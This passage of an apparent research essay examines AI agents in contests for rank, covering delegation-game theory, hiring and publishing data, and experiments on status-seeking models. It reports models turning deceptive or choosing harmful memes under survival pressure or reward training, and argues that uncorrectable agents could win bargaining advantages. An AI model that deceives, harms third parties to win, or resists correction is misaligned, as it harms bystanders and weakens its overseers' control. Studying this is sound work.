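| Cost of high effort | Collective alignment | Average if both got their own best outcome | Best achievable average | Average in equilibrium | Share lost |
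|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.1 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 0.23 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.9 | 82% |

Collective alignment rises along with the loss, because the cost is the one thing Ana and Ben both want to avoid. As the cost approaches 1, the share lost approaches 100%, and the contest becomes the game in the proof of Lemma 2 on a different scale. Above 1, high effort costs more than it gains, so both agents stop and nobody loses anything.

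### How near everyone can come to their ideal

In the second table, the best achievable average falls short of what Ana and Ben would get if each could have their own best outcome. Proposition 7 of *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* limits the size of this gap:

gap ≤ K × (average strength of preferences) × (1 − collective alignment)

K is a constant that depends on how distance is measured, and it is 1 for the measure used in the table. When effort is free, the formula gives a maximum gap of 1.41, and the actual gap is 1. When effort costs 0.9, the maximum is 0.78 and the actual gap is 0.1. High collective alignment therefore guarantees that everyone can come close to their ideal together. Without it, they may still be able to, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

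The paper also tested its measures on randomly generated games with about ten outcomes each, varying one measure at a time and holding the others at 0.9. The principals did better as each measure rose, but low collective alignment limited how well they could do. Alignment mattered more than capability in games this small.

Even nearly identical preferences don't guarantee a good result. The paper's example is the Traveller's Dilemma, in which two travellers each claim compensation for identical lost suitcases. The airline pays both the lower claim, plus a small bonus for the traveller who made it and minus a small penalty for the other. Both want the claims to be high, but each gains by claiming slightly less than the other, so the claims fall to the minimum. In the paper's version, as the number of possible claims grows, collective alignment approaches 1 and the share lost in the only equilibrium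 approaches 100%. Ana and Ben could be in a similar position if they mainly wanted a quiet life but each also wanted to do slightly more than the other.

Agents that cooperate well would avoid the waste, but they might not share the benefit as their principals would like. Suppose Ana's agent represents her preferences on a scale three times as large as the one Ben's agent uses for his. Her agent is still perfectly aligned with her, because multiplying her utility by three doesn't change what she prefers. But if the two agents cooperate to maximise the sum of their own utilities, they will put Ana first. Her 0.5 counts as 1.5 and Ben's −1 counts as −1, so the agents' total is 0.5, compared with 0 for a tie without effort. The total for Ana and Ben themselves is −0.5, also compared with 0 for the tie. The paper proves that perfectly aligned and capable agents always reach an outcome in which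 no principal could gain without another losing. That outcome will have the highest total for the principals only if the agents' scales match theirs.

### Would Ana want a loyal agent?

All this takes the agents as given, but Ana can choose hers, and she may do better with one that does not share her preferences. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, the economist Thomas Schelling recalls an idea he came upon as a student, that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". A general who burns the bridges behind his army can no longer retreat, and an enemy who sees this may retreat instead. Handing a decision to someone with different goals is another way to bind oneself.

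Economists later worked out what this means for companies whose owners hire managers. Suppose two firms sell the same product. The price would be 30 above the cost of making a unit if they sold almost nothing, and it falls by 1 for each unit that either of them sells. If they sell q₁ and q₂ units, the first firm's profit is

q₁ × (30 − q₁ − q₂)

An agent that maximises this profit sells (30 − q₂)/2 units. If both firms have such agents, each sells 10 units at a price 10 above cost and earns a profit of 100.

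The first owner can earn more by giving the agent a bonus of 7.5 for each unit sold. For an AI agent, this bonus need only be a number in its objective, so it costs the owner nothing. The agent now sells (37.5 − q₂)/2 units. The second agent responds by selling less, and they settle at 15 and 7.5 units. The first owner earns 112.5 and the second 56.25. The first agent sells more than would maximise profit against a rival selling 7.5, but the rival sells that amount only because the bonus makes the first agent sell more.

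The second owner can also choose a bonus strategically. If both do, each sets a bonus of 6, and both earn less than they would have with agents that maximised only profit. They earn even less if the agents care only about whose profit is larger.

| What each agent pursues | Units sold by each firm | Price above cost | Profit of each firm | Buyers' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | 10 | 10 | 100 | 200 |
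| Profit plus a strategically chosen sales bonus | 12 | 6 | 72 | 288 |
| A lead in profit | 15 | 0 | 0 | 450 |

In *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, Fershtman and Judd (1987) analysed owners who tie managers' pay to sales as well as profits. When firms compete by choosing how much to produce, owners reward managers for production by more than it adds to profit. When firms with different products compete by setting prices, owners do the opposite and make their managers less eager to sell, because a firm that keeps its price up encourages its rival to do the same.

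An aggressive agent therefore helps Ana if Ben's agent would respond by giving way, but may backfire if Ben's agent would fight back. It would gain her nothing in the previous section's contest for a chair between two equal candidates, because near a tie, small changes in her effort hardly change his best level of effort.

The table also shows that buyers gain when the firms lose. A delegation game counts only the principals' welfare, so agents that agreed to sell 7.5 units each would score perfectly on collective capability, even though the buyers' gain would drop to 112.5. This is a practical concern, because *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes experiments in which independent pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level. Restraint between Ana's and Ben's agents would be easier to welcome, unless their extra effort produced research that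 other people could use.

### Agents built to win

An agent that cares only about its lead in profit sells 15 units whatever its rival does. Against an agent that maximises profit, it earns its owner 112.5, as much as the best possible bonus would. Koçkesen, Ok and Sethi (1997), in *The Strategic Advantage of Negatively Interdependent Preferences*, prove that something similar happens in many games. Under fairly broad conditions, players who care about both their own payoff and how it compares with the average earn higher payoffs than players who care only about their own. The paper also shows that an owner who wants only profit would give a manager some concern for relative profit when the rival firm maximises its own profit.

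Two profit-minded owners would still make a profit. If the rival's agent is certain to sell 15 units, an owner earns 56.25 with an agent that maximises profit and nothing with one that also insists on winning. Each owner would like to be the only one with a ruthless agent. If both can choose how much their agents care about the rival's profit, each will have its agent maximise the owner's profit minus a third of the rival's, and each owner will earn about 84.

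Owners who really want to be ahead lose more. If both owners compare their profits with each other's and p is 1 for both, their loyal agents sell 12 units each, and each owner earns 72. As p rises, their profits fall towards 0. The agents cause this without any strategic instructions, just by pursuing what their owners want.

Rivalrous players don't always come out ahead. In one of Koçkesen and colleagues' counterexamples, both players get 10 if both yield and 1 if both fight. If only one fights, the fighter gets 15 and the other gets 5. A mildly rivalrous player who expects an ordinary opponent to fight will still yield, because 5 is so much better than 1, so being rivalrous brings no advantage.

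Koçkesen and colleagues also consider what happens if successful behaviour spreads, as it might when firms enter and leave an industry or when people's preferences evolve. A rivalrous player who earns more than the others will attract imitators, even if everyone's earnings fall as a result. The same could happen with AI agents if customers copied whichever competitor was doing best. Ana might see that a colleague with an aggressive agent had overtaken her and buy the same one, without noticing that both were doing worse than the year before.

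### Lying to one's own agent

Ana may be able to get this effect from her current agent by giving it false information. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies people whose software learns from repeated play, as advertisers' bidding programs do. Each agent gradually shifts towards the actions that would have worked best against the others' past behaviour. The users only enter information about themselves, such as their costs.

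Kolumbus and Nisan show that a user can often gain by lying to an agent that is trying to help, because the agent takes the other agents' behaviour as given, while the user can anticipate how they will respond. In a two-firm market like the one above, understating one's costs works like a sales bonus. If only one user does it, that user's profit rises from 1/36 to 1/32. If both do it, each earns 1/50, a fall from 100 to 72 on the scale used here. If one firm's costs are much lower than the other's, its owner may instead understate them so far that the rival's agent stops producing, and earn at least as much as by telling the truth.

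Misreporting can also help everybody. In another of their games, one player gets a payoff of 2 by reporting honestly. When both players misreport strategically, that player gets almost 3 and the other gains as well, because their agents reach an outcome that honest reports would have ruled out.

The result closest to a contest for rank concerns players who want opposite things and must be unpredictable to each other. Suppose Ana outshines Ben whenever they speak at the same conference, so she wants to choose the same one as he does and he wants to choose a different one. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that in two-player games of this kind, with two options each, strategic misreporting by both players leaves them with the same payoffs as honesty. In their example, honest reports give the players 1/5 and 1/3. If only the first player misreports, that player's payoff can rise to 1/3, but when both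 choose their best reports, the payoffs are again 1/5 and 1/3. If the total payoff is fixed, as it is for rank, the manipulation only wastes effort.

These proofs apply to agents that learn in the way described, and an agent built on a language model may respond differently. They do show that low individual alignment can be deliberate. Someone who found that Ana's agent didn't share her preferences might conclude that its developers had failed, when Ana had set it up that way to influence Ben's agent.

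### Can the choice be made to stick?

A ruthless agent changes what a rival does only if the rival's agent reacts to it. Koçkesen and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy is a possible objection to their result on managers, since a rival who can't see a manager's contract has no reason to give way. Learning agents partly avoid this problem because they respond to the other agent's behavior and don't need to see its instructions.

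The owner also has to keep the instructions unchanged. Once the second firm has cut back to 7.5 units, the first could raise its profit from 112.5 to about 127 by quietly telling its agent to maximise profit again and sell 11.25 units. But the second agent would then respond, and both firms' profits would gradually return to 100. The advantage goes to an owner who cannot or will not back out, as in Schelling's example of burning bridges.

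This conflicts with one of the main aims of AI safety. An agent that accepts correction from its principal at any time protects her from mistakes about what she wants, but its threats are less convincing because everyone knows she can call it off. People who want an advantage in bargaining could therefore come to prefer agents they cannot correct.

### Choosing preferences as a move in the game

Hadfield and Koh suggest treating the situation as a preference selection game, in which people first choose what their AI agents will want and the agents then bargain over something valuable. Earlier economists had found that a person often gains by sending a negotiator who is less desperate to reach agreement. Human negotiators have their own wants, which limits how far their employers can shape them, but developers could in principle give AI agents almost any preferences. Hadfield and Koh warn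 that this freedom could lead to a "race to the bottom" that destroys what the agents are bargaining over, though they do not prove that it will. They also cite work questioning whether language models have preferences stable enough for people to choose them in this way.

An example shows when the race would continue until both people lose. Suppose Ana and Ben can share a grant of 100 if their agents agree on how to divide it. A flexible agent accepts whatever it can get, and two flexible agents split the money equally. A firm agent insists on 70. If both agents are firm, neither person gets any money. The table shows the money each person receives and their utility if p is 1 for both, so that Ana's utility is her money plus her lead over Ben.

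| | Ana's money | Ben's money | Ana's u | Ben's u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents flexible | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Ana's firm, Ben's flexible | 70 | 30 | 110 | −10 |
| Both agents firm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If Ana and Ben care only about money, neither wants a firm agent when the other has one, since 30 is better than nothing. But each chooses without knowing what the other will do, so both may end up with firm agents. In the equilibrium where they choose at random, each picks a firm agent 40% of the time, so they lose the grant 16% of the time. They get 42 each on average instead of 50.

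If p is 1, Ben would rather lose the grant than take 30 and watch Ana take 70. A firm agent is then the better choice for each of them whatever the other does, so both choose one and the grant is always lost. This happens whenever p is above 0.75, because Ben's utility from giving way is 30 − 40p. About half of Solnick and Hemenway's respondents had a p below 0.4 for income, and for people like them giving way would still be worth it. Fewer people would give way if firm agents insisted on 90 instead of 70, because Ben would then get 10 − 80p by giving way, and the grant would be lost whenever p is above 0.125.

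## Where has AI already changed contests for position?

The contest model predicts that when competing becomes easier, people will do more of it without saving anything, and whoever has to read what they produce will be worse off. People have now competed with AI help for long enough that we can compare this prediction with data, mostly from hiring and academic publishing. In nearly all cases, a person decides what to compete for and uses AI as a tool, so the data tell us more about the effects of making competition easier than about agents that compete on their own.

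### Twice as many applications for the same jobs

The most detailed data come from Freelancer.com, a website where employers post short jobs and workers apply with a price and a brief letter. *Making Talk Cheap* covers about 61,000 small coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, and their 2.7 million applications. The average job drew 29 applications before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and 63 afterwards. Employers filled almost the same share of jobs in both periods, so the average application's chance of success fell by 55%.

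This is close to a pure contest, because an employer hired at most one worker for each job however many applied. Workers wrote each letter faster, averaging about 1.1 minutes in 2024, down from 1.5 before ChatGPT. But if those averages hold for all applications, writing all the letters for a typical job took 68 minutes after ChatGPT, up from 43 before it. Employers ignored a larger share of the letters but still had more to read. The researchers estimate that employers considered about 17 applications per job after ChatGPT, up from about 12.

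AI may not explain the whole increase. In the period after ChatGPT's release, which was about three months shorter than the one before, 46% more workers applied, while the average worker sent only 23% more applications. Workers who had never won a job on the site sent 21% of the applications, up from 13%. Easier applications would be expected to attract newcomers, but some of these people may have joined because they had lost other work. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) mentions a similar rise on LinkedIn, which reported in 2025 that job applications had grown by 45% in a year. Many people attribute that rise to AI, but the figure alone doesn't establish the cause.

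### What a tailored letter is worth

Before ChatGPT, employers could learn something useful about a worker from a cover letter that dealt with the details of the job. *Making Talk Cheap* used a language model to score letters from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely they engaged with the job post. Workers who spent longer on a letter tended to get a higher score, and among those hired, workers with higher scores were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. A score one standard deviation higher raised a worker's chances of being hired as much as a $26 cut in price, when the average winning bid was $113.

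By the spring of 2024, an improvement of one standard deviation in a letter's score was worth only $15, and a hired worker's score no longer predicted how well the job would go. Among letters written with the website's own AI tool, those that took less time scored higher. Employers could still tell a tailored letter from a generic one, but could no longer infer that the sender had made an effort.

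The researchers built a model of the market from data before ChatGPT and used it to estimate what could happen if letters revealed nothing at all. In the simulation, employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Workers as a group lose 4% of what they gain from the market, even though they no longer spend time on letters. Employers gain less than 1%, because lower wages make up for the less able workers they hire. The simulation is an extreme case, since employers still gave letters some weight in 2024.

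Cui and co-authors have better evidence that AI itself caused the change. In April 2023, Freelancer.com launched an AI tool that writes cover letters, but offered it only to workers on its more expensive membership plans. The researchers could therefore compare workers with and without the tool, using 5.8 million applications for programming and marketing jobs. Access made cover letters more tailored and seemed to raise workers' chance of hearing back from an employer by 5.2%, though this second estimate did not hold up in further checks.

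Across the site, the link between a tailored letter and a reply weakened by 52%. Cui and colleagues found no change in the total number of interviews or hires, so any gains for the tool's users probably came at the expense of other applicants. Ana and Ben were in the same position when each had a reason to buy an agent.

The tool improved weak writers' letters most, which under signalling models should make letters less informative. Employers turned instead to workers' reputation scores, which summarise their past work on the site. The link between a worker's score and getting a reply became 22% stronger. Relying on reputation favours established workers over newcomers, and it may be a poor substitute for informative letters. *Making Talk Cheap* estimates that reputation and the other characteristics an employer can see explain only about 3% of the differences in ability that letters used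 to reveal.

### When AI makes ability easier to see

AI doesn't always help weaker candidates most. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) reports experiments in which 343 people wrote pitches for jobs or new businesses. Each person wrote about one field they had worked in and one they hadn't, first without AI and then with the option to revise their pitches using ChatGPT. 801 people with experience of hiring or investing judged which writers had real expertise.

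On average, the evaluators made 4–9% larger errors when writers could use ChatGPT. The evaluators also became more willing to pay for other evidence, such as a background check, so they bore part of the burden of writing becoming easier. But they judged writers from non-English-speaking countries more accurately, because ChatGPT helped the experts in this group more than the non-experts. This may be because people who had worked in a field knew its English vocabulary and could guide ChatGPT better.

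Unlike most employers, the evaluators in these 2023 experiments knew which pitches had been written with AI, and this may have affected their judgments. In *Labor market signals* (2026), AI improved the letters of weaker applicants most but did not get them more interviews, because the improvements were mainly in standard passages that recruiters gave little weight. When recruiters learned that applicants were using AI, they placed more value on good letters written without it. Applicants could therefore still benefit from writing their own letters, at least when recruiters can tell that they did.

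### More papers and smoother prose

A good research paper, unlike a cover letter, is useful to other people even if it doesn't win its author a job. The effect of AI on publishing therefore depends on the content of the extra papers as well as their number.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online, usually before a journal has accepted them. They searched the abstracts for word patterns typical of AI and tracked each author's output before and after the first sign of AI use. After that first sign, authors' output rose relative to that of similar authors who showed no such signs, by 36% on arXiv (fields such as physics and mathematics), 53% on bioRxiv (biology) and 60% on SSRN (mainly social science and law).

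The researchers do not claim that AI caused all of this. People who were about to write more may have been more likely to try AI. They also date an author's first use of AI by a paper, so that date is more likely to fall when the author was already busy. The data end in June 2024, so they provide little evidence about today's much stronger models.

The increase was largest among authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, at 43–89%, compared with 24–46% among authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. AI probably makes the contest fairer in this respect, since fluency in English has little to do with the quality of someone's research.

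AI has also made prose a worse guide to quality. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication in a journal or conference among papers without signs of AI, but with a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. Kusumegi and colleagues found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions in 2024 to ICLR, a large machine learning conference. They fear that editors who can no longer judge by the writing will rely more on an author's reputation and university, much as employers on Freelancer.com turned to reputation scores.

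The evidence is mixed on whether AI-assisted papers are worse in general. *Benchmarking locally hosted language models for journal editorial work* (2026) cites one study in which AI raised researchers' output but lowered its average quality, and another in which both improved. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) examined 69,209 health informatics articles and found that AI-assisted writing was not simply a mark of weaker work. The practice is now normal at least in biomedicine, as the title of *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) indicates.

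AI may also spread recognition a little more widely. Authors who adopted it began citing more recent work, and the papers they cited were, if anything, slightly less famous than those they had cited before.

Editors and reviewers do much of the extra work created by the additional papers. One journal editor quoted in *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026) had seen submissions grow substantially and thought AI was probably one reason. Careful authors could use it to present their work better, which made papers harder to reject at first sight, so more of them went on to associate editors. Another editor had received more incoherent papers, which he rejected quickly, but he couldn't tell whether AI was the cause. The number of reviewers grows much more slowly than the number of papers, so even an increase in good papers would make the review queue longer.

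### 1,665 papers for one conference

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is a leading conference in theoretical computer science, and a paper there can help a young researcher get a job. STOC received about 800 submissions in each of 2025 and 2026. At the beginning of November 2026, the public list of submissions for the June 2027 conference contained 1,665 papers.

STOC's organisers thought they would probably receive 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, and perhaps many more without new rules. In *Explaining the New Policies*, they write that AI has made it much easier for authors to produce papers that solve important open problems without understanding those problems or why anyone cares about them. They worried that the committee would be unable to discuss so many papers properly, and that speakers would be unable to answer basic questions about their own results.

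Under those rules, each author may appear on at most five submissions. The papers are public and carry their authors' names, which STOC had hidden from reviewers since 2023. Authors and reviewers may both use AI, but authors must disclose any substantial use. An author must also record a 20- to 30-minute talk explaining the paper. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, a paper without a video counts as withdrawn, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. The videos were due two weeks after the papers, so fewer than 1,665 papers may have remained under consideration.

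The limit of five is fairly loose, since 333 people working alone could have submitted 1,665 papers between them. The video requirement may have more effect. An author who understands a proof can explain it in an afternoon, while one who doesn't has to learn it first, so the requirement restores some of the difference in effort that makes a signal informative. Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, adds that faking such a video with AI would be too expensive for now. Fortnow worries that reviewers may mark down non-native English speakers, and that the limit of five could hurt students whose supervisors write many papers.

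STOC is only partly a pure contest. The programme has limited room, so if the committee accepts as many papers as before, the average chance of acceptance will halve. Reviewers also have more to read. If three of the committee's 99 members read each paper, each member would have about 50 to read, compared with 24 for 800 submissions, though outside reviewers will do some of this work.

But some of what AI produces in this field is extremely valuable. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Archive for the 'Complexity' Category*, describes a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture released by OpenAI. The conjecture is a famous claim about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. His colleague Dana Moshkovitz studied the proof with other experts and GPT-6 Astra, then gave long talks explaining it. Everyone in the field benefits from such a result, whoever gets the credit. In STOC's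 *Experimental Program* for 2026, the organisers offered authors an AI tool that looked for mistakes before they submitted. Catching an error at that stage helps the author and saves reviewers' time.

AI is the most likely main cause of the jump in submissions. Two other theory conferences, SODA and ITCS, grew by 50% and 66% in a year, which suggests the cause was not specific to STOC. But nobody has published a count of how many of the 1,665 papers relied on AI. ICLR grew even faster, from 12,000 submissions to 20,000 and then 60,000 in two years, but more people now work on AI, the conference's subject.

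A shortage of jobs could also push researchers to submit more. Computational Complexity's *Fall Jobs Post 2026* (2026) describes cutbacks and hiring freezes at many universities, partly because of weak finances and falling student numbers. Richer universities were still hiring, and quite a few departments were advertising several posts.

### Counting only three papers

Researchers care how many papers they publish partly because hiring committees count them. Lance Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, points out that committees did this long before AI, and that young researchers responded by publishing work in the smallest pieces a conference would accept. AI has sped up this existing contest and made recommendation letters harder to interpret, because many of them now seem to be AI-written too. Authors can disclose how they used AI, but Fortnow expects them to word these statements carefully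 once committees start judging people by them.

A group of theory faculty has proposed that departments let candidates choose up to three works from July 2026 onwards to be considered, along with any number of earlier ones. They also want departments to test more thoroughly how well candidates understand this work, for example by having them explain it at a blackboard. Under this proposal, Ana would gain nothing from a fourth paper, so she would do better to improve her best three, which would probably also be more useful to other researchers. Her agent could still help with those three. Fortnow asks whether departments would then be rewarding skill at prompting and access to expensive models.

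Sophie Huiberts reports in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta* that some European universities and research funders already judge applicants on a few selected papers, and that candidates who want those posts or grants care only about their best three. But the practice is far from universal. Every hiring committee Huiberts had served on used it, but only one or two of the jobs Huiberts had applied for did.

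Other institutions are still deciding what to do. After a discussion at its November 2026 meeting, FOCS, the other main general conference in the field, began surveying members about possible changes to reviewing and to the conference itself (Rabani, Canetti and Servedio, *FOCS community survey*).

### Where AI acts alone

Some workers on Freelancer.com let software do nearly all the work of competing for jobs. Cui and colleagues found that workers sent most of the letters written by the site's AI tool with little or no editing, though they still had to choose the job and click a button. In the data behind *Making Talk Cheap*, about a quarter of applications had no record of the worker opening the job post before applying. The researchers think these workers probably used software that collected the posts automatically. Valid records of workers opening the post first were even rarer before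 ChatGPT, so this kind of automation didn't begin with language models.

The clearest case of AI acting alone is on the employer's side. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) describes an experiment in which a recruitment firm randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The AI conducted its interviews without a recruiter, but human recruiters evaluated all the applicants and decided whom to hire. AI-led interviews resulted in 12% more job offers, contrary to professional recruiters' predictions.

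The AI interviews were useful if they helped recruiters recognise suitable people they would otherwise have missed. But a higher offer rate in one group doesn't prove that the total number of jobs increased. If the firm's clients had a fixed number of vacancies, some of the extra offers to people interviewed by AI may otherwise have gone to applicants interviewed by a human.

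## How do AI agents behave when rank or status is at stake?

The data on hiring and publishing mostly show people competing with AI's help, whereas in laboratory experiments language models make the choices themselves. Researchers have used these experiments to study whether models can imitate status-seeking people, whether models seek status without being asked, and whether an agent will pursue status for its principal at other people's expense. They have learned much more about the first two questions than about the third.

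### Simulated shoppers

In *A Generative Model of Conspicuous Consumption and Status Signaling* (2026), Cross, Grau-Moya and colleagues at Google DeepMind had the language model Gemma-3-27B play 50 people from Los Angeles. Over five simulated days, the characters could buy food, gadgets, clothes and accessories. In one condition, each character also went on a first date every day. A line of text described something their date was wearing, such as a Rolex watch, and the two then talked for 80 turns. In the control condition, the characters only shopped.

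Status goods, meaning expensive clothes and accessories, made up 35% of purchases when the characters dated and 21% when they didn't. The gap was wider for their share of bids, which was 31% with dating and 12% without. Some prices rose steeply. In one run, a Beanie Baby that the researchers had included as a cheap toy went from $9 to $200.

Because the model might simply have learned from its training text that people admire Rolexes, Cross and colleagues repeated the experiment with invented brands, such as the "Auric Meridian Watch". Status goods made up 29% of purchases with dates and 18% without. The model could still recognise the invented goods as luxuries because their prices and descriptions resembled those of real ones, but this was true in both conditions and can't explain the difference.

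The researchers also tested whether rising prices attracted buyers. When they held every price at its starting level, the share of purchases that went to status goods rose to 48%, so the characters did not need to see a price rise to want something. Price may still have mattered, because a Chanel handbag is expensive even at its starting price.

It is less clear that the characters wanted to outrank anyone. The researchers' theory is that people copy what they see others like them doing, and each character chose partly by answering the question "What does a person like me do in a situation like this?" Someone who buys a Rolex after seeing one on a date may want to fit in. The same method made characters more likely to give large public donations to charity (35% with dates, 26% without). It also shifted the colour they chose for a social media banner, though no colour gives anyone a higher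 rank. The experiment is good evidence that a model can reproduce the spread of a fashion, but we can learn little from it about how the same model would behave as Ana's agent. A model can play a status-conscious shopper without giving weight to status when it books her a flight.

### Senior and junior models

In a master's thesis, *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, Barkett (2026) tested whether models defer to a partner with a higher title. Two copies of a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, each rated how positive a film review was. Each then received its partner's title and rating and could change its own answer. The copy labelled a junior trainee moved towards its partner's rating in 59% of trials, compared with 24% for the copy labelled a senior expert and team leader.

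Titles mattered less when the partners differed in ability. GPT-3.5-turbo, an older model, deferred in about 78% of trials whatever its title. Its partner, GPT-4.1-nano, deferred in 37% of trials as the senior and around 75% as the junior.

Psychologists count voluntary deference as part of status, so in this sense the models granted each other status. They did not seek it, because they had no way to earn a better title and nothing to gain from one. Deferring to an expert may also simply be a sensible way to get the right answer. The finding matters for Ana and Ben mainly if their agents meet. Ben's agent might give way more readily if Ana's introduced itself as acting for a senior professor, though nobody tested this.

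### Giving up points to stay ahead

*neuralFOMO* (Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues, 2025) looked for envy more directly. Eight models, including GPT-5-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick, each chose among four ways of allocating points to themselves and another model. Each model then learned whether it was ahead or behind, and later what the other had supposedly chosen, and could change its answer each time.

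The table shows one set of options. Its last column shows how strong a positional concern (p) would make each option the best, based on the formula used here for a single rival, own points plus p times the lead.

| Option | Own points | Other model's points | Lead | Best choice if p is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | −2 | below 0.2 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 3 | between 0.2 and 2 |
| C | 2 | −2 | 4 | between 2 and 3 |
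| D | −1 | −6 | 5 | above 3 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 kept choosing option B. Llama 4 Maverick began with moderate options, then moved to ones that took many points from the other model, even when Llama lost points too. In another version of the game, a Qwen model gave up four points to lower its opponent's score after the opponent made an aggressive move.

Some models chose B and explained their choice in terms of fairness or mutual benefit, so Ramamoorthy and colleagues describe them as ethical or cooperative. In the version where those explanations appear, B gave the model 4 points and the other player 2, while A would have given them 5 and 7, so both would have been better off with A. GPT-5-mini explained more candidly that A would have left it behind the other player.

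These choices look like a mild positional concern, but the instructions may have prompted them. The instructions described the game as a 100-point evaluation, and Claude referred to "a competitive evaluation" when it explained its choice. A model that took the game for a contest would have had reason to protect its lead. The points also couldn't be exchanged for anything, so giving one up was little sacrifice.

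The researchers also gave the models questionnaires written for people. Average ratings of distress at being outperformed ranged from 4.73 to 6.73 on a 7-point scale starting at 1. These ratings are weaker evidence than the game, because a model asked to describe its reaction to a more successful rival may write what a character in that position would say.

Models can be generous when the instructions don't suggest a competition. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) tested GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models in the dictator game, in which one player decides how to split a sum of money with another who has no say. It found that the models gave away more than people usually do.

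### Only one winner

*The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) shows the effect of instructions most clearly. In this experiment, four of the best models at the time (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok-4 and Claude Opus 4) debated a series of questions with and without being told that only one of them could win and that the loser "will be removed from the platform".

Another model scored each answer for boasting, inflammatory language, attacks on opponents and flattery. On topics that called for a persuasive essay, the average score rose from 0.27 in the ordinary debate to 1.18 in the contest, while a measure of factual accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.26. Competition raised the behaviour score much less on questions with a correct answer (from 0.07 to 0.19), where a model has less to gain from boasting because anyone can check the answer.

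Without the warning, the models hardly competed, apart from a little boasting, which is evidence against a strong preference for rank. The warning also paired rivalry with a threat of removal, so the models may have competed to avoid being removed, much as Postlewaite's savers wanted wealth for what it would bring. When a neutral judge commented on every round, the score on persuasive topics fell from 1.18 to 0.71. But on questions with a correct answer, accuracy in the contest was lower with the judge (0.10) than without (0.20).

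Outside the laboratory, researchers have studied agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) covers 12 days in January and February 2026. It measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one member has everything. The coefficient was 0.601 for posts and 0.992 for upvotes, meaning a few accounts received nearly all the upvotes. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents and found that they posted more after one of their posts received many upvotes.

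An agent that sought status would do this, but so would one whose owner had asked it to build an audience. The unequal upvotes aren't evidence of what any agent wanted either, because a site that promotes popular posts can produce them whatever the agents want. *Let There Be Claws* also reports signs of automated posting and notes that agents could create digital tokens on the site, which gave their owners a possible financial motive.

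### Trained to win an audience

A developer can also make a model competitive by rewarding whatever wins. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and an audience of 20 characters played by GPT-4o-mini picked the better one. They then trained the model on the winning messages. In a second method, they also trained it to predict what the audience thought of each message.

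The table gives results for the second method. The gain is how far the trained model's win rate against its untrained version exceeded 50%. The last two columns give the percentage of messages that GPT-4o flagged as misrepresenting a product or spreading disinformation.

| Task and model | Gain (percentage points) | Flagged before training | Flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
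| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. Most of the increases were small in absolute terms. The 14% rise in deceptive marketing that El and Zou report in their abstract is an increase from 2.3% to 2.6% in Llama's sales pitches. The 6.3% gain in sales they report alongside it came from the other training method. The best evidence of a serious problem is Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation nearly tripled. Disinformation fell in Llama's posts on the same task, so training to win doesn't always make a model less honest.

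Real people, like the simulated audience, preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches to the untrained model's, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons. If a developer trained Ana's agent on whatever publicity attracted the most followers, the agent might therefore exaggerate her results even if nobody asked it to.

### Choosing harmful memes for a client

*MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the case of an agent with a principal. Ten models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose memes to post in online communities and earned "karma", a score based on upvotes and downvotes. Some memes were harmful, for example because they contained slurs or false claims about a public figure. In most rounds a harmful meme could earn the most karma, but moderators might remove it. The models had information about the risk of removal but not about the higher reward.

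All ten models chose harmful memes more often when the instructions made their survival in the game depend on their earnings. The average increase was 14.8 percentage points, and GPT-5.1's rate rose from 39% to 61%. Models that adopted this strategy did so from the first round, so they were not reacting to losses.

Sakib and colleagues then had three of the models advise a client instead of playing for themselves. The models chose harmful memes even more often, by 9.1 points on average, and mentioned the harm in a larger share of these choices. The memes harmed the people they targeted, not the client's competitors. The client wanted karma, and nothing suggests that the client cared about finishing ahead of anyone in particular.

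### How much does a stronger agent gain?

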